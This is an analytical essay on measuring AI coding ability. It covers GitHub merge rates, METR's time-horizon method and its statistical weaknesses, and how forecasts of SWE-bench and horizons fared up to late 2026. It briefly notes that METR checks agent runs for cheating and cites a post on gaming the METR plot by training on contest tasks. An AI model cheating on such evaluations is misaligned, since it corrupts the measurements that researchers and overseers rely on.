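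Hua also used a natural experiment. From June 12, 2026, a US export control directive blocked access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. For 297 developers who had used Fable 5, the merge share was 1.4 points higher when the model was available than during the suspension (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Any effect would have been diluted because the developers used Fable 5 for only some of their work, especially after access returned, when it appeared in 27% of their pull requests.

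These estimates are much more precise than METR's slope for 2025, but they measure something less sensitive to code quality. In the upgrades Hua examined, developers who switched were already getting about 95% of their pull requests merged, so the share had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, the person who opened the pull request also merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% had no approval from any other account. A better AI model could save a developer an hour of repairs without changing whether the pull request gets merged, because the developer would have merged the repaired patch anyway.

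Developers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which can keep the merge share level or even lower it. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe two pull requests that Codex produced for the Kiln project. The earlier one made a narrow change to the test setup and took about a day to merge. The later one made a broad change and took about two weeks.

Newer benchmarks avoid some of these problems but don't provide the missing comparison. FrontierCode scores, for example, can't extend METR's series, because Lu and colleagues used different tasks and replaced live review with a rubric.

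Even a new maintainer study that used METR's tasks wouldn't settle the question if it covered only 2026 AI models. If it found a raw merge rate of 50%, the rate might have risen steadily from 20% in early 2025, or it might have stayed near 25% until autumn and then jumped. METR also warns that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more code, so a 2026 reviewer might judge the old patches differently.

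To find out whether merge rates stopped rising in 2025, researchers would need to compare more AI models from that year on the same tasks, with the same reviewers. They could mix patches from older and newer models and hide from the reviewers which model wrote each patch. They might not need to rerun the older models, because METR took its patches from Epoch AI's stored runs. Maintainers could now review any such patches that still exist for other 2025 models.

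## What does a time horizon add to a success rate?

A success rate depends on which tasks a benchmark includes, so the same agent can score well on small bug fixes and badly on large redesigns. METR's time horizon instead measures ability by task length. It is the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks that an AI model is expected to complete half the time. Tasks can always get longer, so a horizon can keep doubling after scores on an older benchmark approach 100%. But to estimate a horizon, METR has to know how long each task takes people and assume how difficulty grows with length.

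### How METR estimates a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has five steps:

1. Pay skilled people to do each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the result is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes.
2. Run the AI model on each task six times in a harness. A program scores each run, and people check suspicious runs for cheating.
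3. For each AI model, fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task length.
4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the time horizon.
5. Plot the horizons against the AI models' release dates and fit a trend. If the horizons grow exponentially, they form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and its slope gives the doubling time.

The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people METR hires to attempt them have about five years of relevant experience on average. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each task typically had about four human attempts. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

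The logistic curve in step 3 shows success rate falling as task length increases, whereas the logistic curves that forecasters fit to benchmark scores rise over calendar time. Release dates aren't used until step 5, so fitting a logistic curve in step 3 doesn't imply that progress will level off or that horizons will grow exponentially.

### A worked example

For one AI model, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

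where p is the probability of success and t is the task length in minutes. The number α is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the length doubles. At a success rate of 50% the log-odds are zero, so

time horizon = 2^(α / β).

In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* adds that its 80% horizon, the length at which it should succeed four times out of five, was only 27 minutes. Those two figures imply that α is about 3.31 and β about 0.405. Putting them back into the formula gives

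2^(3.31 / 0.405) = 2^8.17 ≈ 289 minutes,

which is 4 hours 49 minutes. For the 80% horizon, the log-odds are ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386, so the length is 2^((3.31 − 1.386) / 0.405) ≈ 27 minutes.

The same curve predicts 88% success on ten-minute tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 would score 83% on a benchmark with nine ten-minute tasks for every eight-hour one, and 47% on a benchmark with the reverse mix. Its time horizon would be the same in both cases, provided the curve is right.

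Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of about five hours doesn't mean that the agent works for five hours. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so the agent doesn't have a 50% chance on every five-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

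The times are also for people new to the project, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Maintainers would probably be faster because they know the code, and might finish a task that METR rates at two hours in much less time.

### Horizons based on merge decisions

METR applied the same method to its maintainer study, fitting one set of curves to test results and another to merge decisions:

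| AI model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

METR considers the large gap in level between test-based and maintainer-based horizons the most robust result of this analysis. One of its charts labels the average gap as 27.5 hours, but the unit must be minutes. The test-based horizons in the table average 31.8 minutes and the maintainer-based ones 4.4 minutes, a difference of 27.4 minutes.

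The table also shows that a horizon still depends on the tasks used to measure it. GPT-5's horizon is 39 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, scored by its tests, and 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's own tasks. Part of the difference may arise because SWE-bench Verified uses engineers' guesses about how long a fix would take, while METR timed people on most of its tasks.

### Why the doubling times are so uncertain

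A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons in the table gives a doubling time of about 4 months for the test-based horizon and about 14 months for the maintainer-based one. METR estimates that the test-based doubling time is 9.8 months shorter, with a 95% interval from 158 months shorter to 2 months longer. METR says this interval is too wide to take seriously.

One cause is that task lengths vary little. The engineers who screened SWE-bench Verified estimated that about 90% of its tasks take under an hour, choosing from broad time ranges instead of giving exact times. METR replaced each range with its geometric mean, so every task in the range from 15 minutes to an hour counts as a 30-minute task, and most tasks in the benchmark have one of just two lengths.

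Suppose the short tasks count as 5 minutes and the longer ones as 30, and maintainers would merge an agent's patches for 40% of the short tasks and 25% of the longer ones. Neither rate reaches 50%, so the curve has to continue below 5 minutes to find the horizon. It crosses 50% at about 1.8 minutes. The table below changes only the merge rate on short tasks:

| Merge rate on 5-minute tasks | Merge rate on 30-minute tasks | Estimated horizon |
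| --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | 25% | 30 seconds |
| 40% | 25% | 1.8 minutes |
| 45% | 25% | 3.4 minutes |

A 10-point difference in one merge rate changes the time horizon almost sevenfold. With 40 short tasks, the standard error of a 40% merge rate is about 8 points, so chance could easily produce a difference that large. Tasks that took people one minute, or many tasks that took them several hours, would give a much more precise estimate of the slope.

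The other cause is that a doubling time is 12 months divided by the number of doublings per year. At 0.9 doublings a year it is 13 months, at 0.075 it is 160 months, and if the horizon isn't growing it is infinite. When the data can't rule out growth close to zero, the interval for the doubling time therefore stretches over many years. The growth rates themselves are easier to compare. In this small sample, they are about 2.8 doublings a year by tests and 0.9 by maintainers.

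So the horizons say even less than the merge rates about whether the gap was widening.

### A stretch where length hardly matters

Doubling a task's length might not make it equally harder at every length. METR's curve assumes that it does: the log-odds fall by β between 2 and 4 minutes, and by β again between 2 and 4 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 by replacing the straight line with a flexible one:

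ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂(t)).

The function f converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for AI models. The function can be curved, but a longer task can never count as easier. The researchers fitted a single f to the results from all 26 AI models.

One study fitted a flexible curve relating task difficulty to task length, and found that difficulty is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted success on unseen families of tasks better than a straight line did on all 12 measures tested, though most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the two methods give nearly the same horizons.

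All five maintainer-based horizons, from 2 to 8 minutes, fall in the range where success rates change little with task length. Suppose an agent's success rate falls only from 55% on 2-minute tasks to 45% on 30-minute tasks, which puts its 50% horizon at about 8 minutes. Raising its success rate by 5 points at every length would move the horizon to 30 minutes, and lowering it by 5 points would move it to 2 minutes. A modest change in ability, or a little bad luck, can therefore shift the measured horizon by about two doublings.

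If SWE-bench Verified behaves like METR's tasks, the rise in the table from 2 minutes for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 8 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reflect a small improvement. The rise from 4 to 31 minutes, as measured by tests, also crosses most of the flat stretch. Even the sixfold gap between tests and maintainers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may represent a smaller difference in difficulty than the gap between 2 and 12 hours.

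But nobody has shown that the flat stretch exists for merge decisions. Nguyen and Fithian studied tasks that a program scores, and the difficulty of satisfying a maintainer might grow differently with task length, for example because a longer change gives a reviewer more code to object to. The maintainer study has too few tasks of different lengths to test this. For now, the gap in percentage points is a better summary than the ratio of the horizons because it doesn't depend on converting minutes to difficulty.

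Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI model's general ability on the tasks (α in the formula) without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). METR's main chart therefore seems to track ability well, even if a particular number of minutes doesn't always accurately describe what an AI model can do.

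### Horizons in late 2026

METR's first time horizons, published in March 2025, doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January. It did not rerun the models from before 2023, so it combined their old horizons with new ones for later models, and again found a doubling time of 196 days. The points fitted a straight line slightly less well than before.

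By May, these tasks were becoming too easy for the best AI models, and METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Estimating a horizon requires tasks both shorter and longer than it. If an AI model succeeds on almost everything, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of long tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, a range of nearly four doublings. Tasks were also sparse in the first version. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* counted only six tasks of 2 to 4 hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests, so an AI company could have raised its models' horizons by training them on such contests.

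METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public AI models on tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Growth from 1 to 27 hours at that rate takes about 17 months, so the three figures are consistent.

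Forecasts depend heavily on the growth rate. A doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by 10 each year, which would take it from 27 hours to about 270. The older figure of 196 days multiplies it by 3.6, which would take it to about 98 hours. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in their data. If difficulty has another flat stretch at, say, 40 to 200 hours, horizons could rise quickly across that range without much improvement in the AI models.

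The update also included tasks that a program can't easily score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, and graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Kinniment and colleagues did, however, find improvement on hard-to-score tasks. On coding and optimization tasks, the AI models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

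The difference is probably due in part to training. Companies improve AI models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and a program can assign rewards automatically when it can check the answer. Epoch AI gives the same reason for doubting that the recent acceleration in coding and mathematics extends to work that is harder to verify. A program can check part of what makes a change mergeable, such as whether a bug is gone, but it is harder to reward an agent for choosing the design that a particular maintainer wants. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks therefore doesn't mean that an agent could get 27-hour changes merged half the time.

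### How accurate are the human times?

METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it often comes from a few people who differ widely in speed. In a check published on November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final results:

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Intervals around horizons widen by 14% |
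| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| All variations tested | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

A 2.3-fold error would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62 hours. But if all the human times are wrong by the same factor, all the horizons change by that factor and the slope of the trend stays the same, which is why the doubling time is much more stable than the horizons.

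METR averages only the times of successful attempts, so its estimates of task length can be too short. If three people give up on a task after ten hours and a fourth finishes in four, the task counts as a four-hour task, although most people would need longer. Adjusting for failed attempts increases the estimated length of difficult tasks and so raises the horizons. METR also points out that its times are probably too long for an expert doing the same job as part of a normal week, because the people it hired were unfamiliar with the work.

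The doubling time would change if the error grew or shrank with task length. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Stronger people would work faster, making long tasks look shorter than they are. Since newer AI models' horizons depend mainly on long tasks, those horizons would be underestimated, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

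### Which growth curve?

METR fits an exponential trend to its time horizons. In its original March 2025 analysis, this fitted much better than a straight line (the same number of extra minutes each year) or a hyperbola (growth that reaches infinity on a particular date). METR rejects a logistic trend over calendar time, which would level off at a ceiling, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and because early data barely constrain where the ceiling would be, though neither reason rules one out.

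Statistician Jonas Moss went further in a February 2026 LessWrong post, which Nguyen and Fithian list among the statistical critiques of the chart. He argued that METR's data can't distinguish between different trajectories. This could happen with curves that are more alike than a straight line and an exponential. If horizons followed an exponential trend for two years, a curve whose doubling time gradually shortens could stay within a factor of 1.4 of that trend the whole time. One year after that period, it would be about 7 times as high as the exponential, and two years after, about 90 times.

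A difference of half a doubling is small compared with the uncertainty in a single model's horizon, which is nearly four doublings for Claude Opus 4.6. Many AI models constrain the trend better than one does, but they are all measured on the same tasks and human completion times, so their errors don't fully cancel. A longer history helps only if a single curve describes all of it. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability, which seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. If so, horizons from 2019 to 2023 provide little information about the current rate.

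As with benchmark scores, the choice of curve has little effect on a forecast one doubling ahead but a large effect on one several years ahead. Judging how accurate earlier extrapolations were is a separate task that requires comparing them with later results.

### Are the tasks too clean?

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects mainly to the tasks themselves, which he considers so contrived that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI could replace knowledge workers. He draws on differences that METR's researchers listed in their original paper:

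- A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be and how much judgement it requires.
- The agent never has to work or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish mistakes severely.

Writing a patch for a real project often differs from METR's tasks in the first of these ways, and sometimes in all four. A maintainer may reject working code, another contributor may be editing the same file, and a bad database change can permanently destroy data. Witkin also thinks METR timed too few people, and that they were a biased sample of its own peers. ErnestScribbler's results suggest that this second problem affects the horizons more than the growth rate.

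METR accepts much of the first objection. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, and reports that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a program scoring it. It says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of economically valuable work, although it found similar exponential growth in the other fields it examined.

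Records of real work give some idea of how large the difference is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can turn these rates into rough horizons by placing the tasks at the geometric means of their ranges, 2.8 and 5.7 hours. METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October figure is about a twelfth of the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues report for checkable tasks. The comparison is loose because the AI models, tasks and time estimates all differ. Each of our horizons is also calculated from only two success rates and lies outside or near the edge of the range of task lengths they cover.

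Naam makes a similar comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about both current abilities and future growth. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His case is strong for current abilities but weaker for growth. Our rough 50% horizons double about every 5 months, compared with 3.6 months in METR's update, but two success rates per month are far too little data to establish a difference. As on GitHub, people may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved.

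Success on OpenAI's real tasks rose quickly at both lengths over the same year, so the growth isn't confined to artificial benchmarks. Witkin's conclusion that the chart reveals almost nothing is therefore too strong. But success also depends heavily on the type of work, even within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code for running AI models, so no single time horizon describes both.

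## How accurate have forecasts of coding ability been?

Well-known forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores for 2025 were 6 to 11 percentage points too high, while most forecasts of time horizons for 2026 were too low. The apparent size of each error depends partly on which harness and tasks the forecaster had in mind.

### Forecasts of SWE-bench Verified

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025. One of its authors explained in a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) that "mid-2025" meant the end of August. The authors' own assessment, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), put the best actual score at 74.5%.

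Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for January 2026, one for the best public harness and one for their own simple harness. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes the survey of 421 respondents that produced the third forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the survey's median answers with the results at the end of 2025.

| Forecast | Method | Harness | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
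| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Scenario | Not stated | 85% by end of August 2025 | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |
| AI Digest survey, November 2024 to January 2025 | Median of individual forecasts | Any, with one attempt per task | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | Logistic curve, using release dates and Elo ratings | Best public harness | 87% in January 2026 | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
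| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | Same | Their simple harness | 54% in January 2026 | No run in the same harness; 75.8% in Vals AI's minimal one | Probably about 20 points too low |

The error in AI 2027's forecast depends on whether an agent may draft several patches and submit the best one. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports scores of 80% for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, and calls the forecast remarkably close. These higher scores probably come from runs with several drafts.

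Measured progress also depends on the starting point. The AI Futures Project starts from 72%, so the best score rose by 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or 19%. If we use scores with several drafts throughout, the starting point is the 70.3% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached in a custom harness, and the rise to 80% is 9.7 of the predicted 14.7 points, or 66%.

The survey had a similar problem. AI Digest counted only scores from a single attempt per task, so it excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI announced for o3 while the survey was open. But Epoch AI lists 71.7% as the score at the time for people who answered after the announcement, and some of them still reasoned from the older score of 55%. The median forecast implied a rise of 33 points from 55%, or 16 points from 71.7%, while the best score actually rose by 26 or 9 points, respectively.

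Respondents argued that the score would rise fast because AI companies were tuning their models for this benchmark, the tasks suited reasoning models, and scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was puzzled that the score had stopped short of 90%. It doubted that faulty tasks were the cause, because it estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty and because 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one AI model.

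Later scores support Epoch AI's view that faulty tasks weren't capping the score near 80%. The best reported score was still 80.9% in February 2026, but Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% by September 1. The survey's forecast of 88% was therefore at most eight months too early.

### The simple harness that stopped mattering

Pimpale and colleagues' other forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. Their simple harness gave the AI model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in this harness, compared with 62.2% in the best public harness for that model.

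The researchers fitted one curve to the 17 AI models they had tested in the simple harness, and another that also included the best public results. The forecasts for January 2026 were 33 points apart, so the curves implied that a simple harness would remain a serious handicap. (The introduction to their paper gives slightly different forecasts, 55% and 85%, which are 30 points apart.)

GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 75.8% in Vals AI's minimal harness, only 5 points below the best reported score from any harness. The 54% forecast was for a different simple harness, so we can't calculate its exact error, but the difference between the harnesses is unlikely to explain the gap of about 20 points.

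The forecast dates follow the same pattern. The central estimate for reaching 90% with a simple harness was January 2028, but Claude Opus 5 passed that level in Vals AI's minimal harness at least 16 months earlier. The central estimate for the best public harness was March 2026, and the actual date fell between February and September, well inside the researchers' 95% interval.

One likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which Pimpale and colleagues had warned might make even their more optimistic forecast too slow. Most of their data came from models that improved mainly through larger training runs. When they wrote, OpenAI's o1 had just introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Such models may plan and check their work without a harness that prompts them to.

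Their method also made errors in both directions on different benchmarks, as did the survey respondents:

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, January 2026 | Survey median, end of 2025 | Outcome, end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

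The RE-Bench comparison is rough because the outcome covers only five of the seven tasks and because Pimpale and colleagues based their forecast on runs with little tuning. Still, a forecaster who saw only one row might conclude that these methods overestimate progress (from the first row) or underestimate it (from the second).

### From a one-hour horizon to 27 hours

Time horizons have no maximum, so errors in the growth rate can compound for longer. Suppose a forecaster started from a horizon of one hour in March 2025 and wanted to predict November 2026, 20 months later. With a constant doubling time,

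horizon = 1 hour × 2^(20 / doubling time in months).

A doubling time of seven months gives 2^2.86 ≈ 7 hours. A doubling time of four months gives 2^5 = 32 hours.

Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. Growth from 1 to 27 hours over these 20 months is about 4.75 doublings, or one about every 4.2 months. The faster extrapolation was slightly too high, and the slower one was too low by a factor of almost four.

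The 3.6-month doubling time that METR fitted to its newer data would give a horizon of 47 hours after 20 months. This needn't conflict with the 27-hour figure, because a fitted line doesn't have to pass through the first and last points, and the AI model with the 27-hour horizon may have come out some months before the report.

The comparison is approximate mainly because METR measured the 27 hours on new tasks. If only the new tasks' human times had the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered, the true doubling time could be from 3.4 to 5.6 months, which is still shorter than seven months.

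In March 2025, a forecaster could have used either the 212-day doubling time that METR's original paper gave for 2019 to 2025 or the 118-day doubling time it gave for the period since 2024. The longer period included more AI models, but the shorter one turned out to give the more accurate forecast.

### Forecasts made during 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, faced the same choice in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest horizon, at about five hours. As she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a seven-month doubling time implied a horizon of 16 hours by the end of the year, the rate since 2024 implied 43, and the rate during 2025 alone implied 54. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40.

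In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14.5 hours, and in March it corrected the estimate to about 12 hours. Cotra decided that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

So far, her original forecast looks better than the revision. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, growth from 27 to 100 hours would take almost seven months, but only about six weeks of the year were left when METR published its November results. However, the 27-hour figure covers only public models, and the new tasks may not match the ones she had in mind.

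Her revision relied on a very noisy measurement. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. Lee warned in April that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months might be a statistical artifact.

Other forecasters were much too cautious. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on April 20, 2026. It asked for the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. (Superforecasters are people with excellent records at predicting world events.) The table puts these forecasts beside the others:

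| Forecast | Horizon | Predicted | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven-month doubling from March 2025 | 50% | 7 hours in November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |
| Four-month doubling from March 2025 | 50% | 32 hours in November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |
| Planned Obsolescence, January 2026 | 50% | 24 hours by end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November |
| Planned Obsolescence, revised within weeks | 50% | Over 100 hours by end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November |
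| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 80% | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | An AI model from April reached 3 hours |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 80% | 3.5 hours by end of 2026 | Same |
| Forecasting Research Institute, public | 80% | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Same |

The outcome in the last three rows comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. METR published its result for Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, before the survey closed. The experts' median of 3.4 hours implies 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or a doubling time of about seven months. Their forecast roughly matched the old trend, more than a year after METR had reported a faster one.

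### An S-curve that flattened too early

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's data fitted a slowdown at least as well as exponential growth. Their logistic curve had its midpoint in June 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow.

The logistic fit minimizes the squared errors in the horizons themselves, whereas METR fits a line to their logarithms. A curve that is 50% too low misses GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes by 2 minutes, but it misses GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes by more than an hour. The logistic fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few AI models, while METR's fit gives both errors equal weight.

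The logistic curve had a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because METR never tried to minimize errors in minutes. The researchers also measured both errors on the same AI models they used to fit the curves.

The paper doesn't give a number for the curve's ceiling, but we can estimate it as twice the curve's value at its midpoint in June 2025. The longest horizon was about one hour in March and 2 hours 17 minutes in August, and the curve follows the data closely, so its value at the midpoint must lie between the two. The ceiling is therefore between about 2 and 4.6 hours.

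Claude Opus 4.5 came out on November 24, 2025, five days after the newest model in the data, and METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. That estimate was available before Ge and colleagues published their paper. GPT-5.2 followed in December with a horizon of about 6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with about 12 hours. By November, the best public models had reached 27 hours. Some of these estimates are very uncertain, but together they rule out a ceiling below 5 hours.

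Ge and colleagues also proposed a second curve, which multiplies two S-curves:

horizon = base ability × (1 + reasoning ability).

(The full version also has constants that set the size of each part.) The idea is that older methods of improving AI models had stopped producing much improvement just as training for reasoning began to work. In the fitted model, base ability passed its midpoint in November 2024, and reasoning ability would pass its midpoint in June 2026. Overall growth would look exponential for a while, then stop unless researchers found another breakthrough.

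This curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. It was too low even before it began to flatten, because a seven-month doubling from one hour in March 2025 gives a time horizon of only about 5 hours by July 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 had more than double that in February 2026.

Later data partly support the researchers' warning that exponential forecasts were fragile. The exponential with a seven-month doubling time also failed, but because growth was faster than METR's long-run trend, not because it had slowed.

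### How one AI model changed an estimate

Also in February 2026, one forecaster tried to predict the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex before METR published any. The forecaster combined scores from ten benchmarks into a single capability number, much as Ho and colleagues did, then used data on eight AI models from 2025 to convert that number into a time horizon.

In the first results, GPT-5.3 Codex was near the 8.7 hours that the forecaster's Twitter followers expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 was far above the 7.9 hours they expected. Yet Codex scored slightly higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 65% to 63%, and that was the only benchmark for which both models had scores. Claude's lead came mostly from a high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles for which Codex had no score and which the fit estimated to be the hardest benchmark.

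Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also did very well on ARC-AGI-2. Including its scores in the fit lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-bench Pro. This helped Codex, which had a SWE-bench Pro score, and hurt Claude, which didn't. Codex moved slightly ahead, although nobody had retested either model.

Companies choose which scores to publish, so the gaps in the data aren't random. Before Gemini's release, the forecaster suspected this and adjusted the estimates by hand to 8.7 hours for Claude and 8.25 for Codex. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude, but that estimate is too uncertain to show which version of the method was better.

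### Who forecast best?

Todd compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results up to October 2026. He concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little:

| Group | Todd's finding |
| --- | --- |
| Superforecasters and the general public | Too slow by the most |
| AI experts | Better, but still too slow |
| Leaders of AI companies | Slightly too fast; what they predicted within six months took six to 18 |
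| Todd himself | More bullish than most, but usually too slow |

Two of Todd's own forecasts concern programming. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the averages for experts, superforecasters and the public. AI models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon, predicting 6 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of roughly 5 to 9 hours. That forecast seemed on track in October.

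He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misjudged how scores rise from a low level. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like one from 10% to 12%.

A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to a score's log-odds, nearly as much as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.81) and far more than a rise from 10% to 12% (0.20). So a forecaster who adds the same number of percentage points to a low score each year will badly underestimate future scores on a benchmark that is about to enter the steep part of its curve.

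Todd's results don't amount to many independent tests, because if AI progress speeds up, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue are all likely to be too low. His conclusion also doesn't hold for SWE-bench Verified in 2025, where AI Digest's respondents overestimated the score. They probably expected faster AI progress than Todd's comparison groups did, since AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Scores on the benchmark had also already passed 50%, so the mistake Todd describes with low scores would have mattered less.

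### Was it the curve, the target or the pace?

Most of the errors in the horizon forecasts arose because growth sped up. Forecasts based on the seven-month doubling trend were far too low, while those based on the faster trend since 2024 were close. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that two AI 2027 forecasters made this correction, shortening their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

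Progress may have sped up again since then. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. METR's November results show no slowdown yet.

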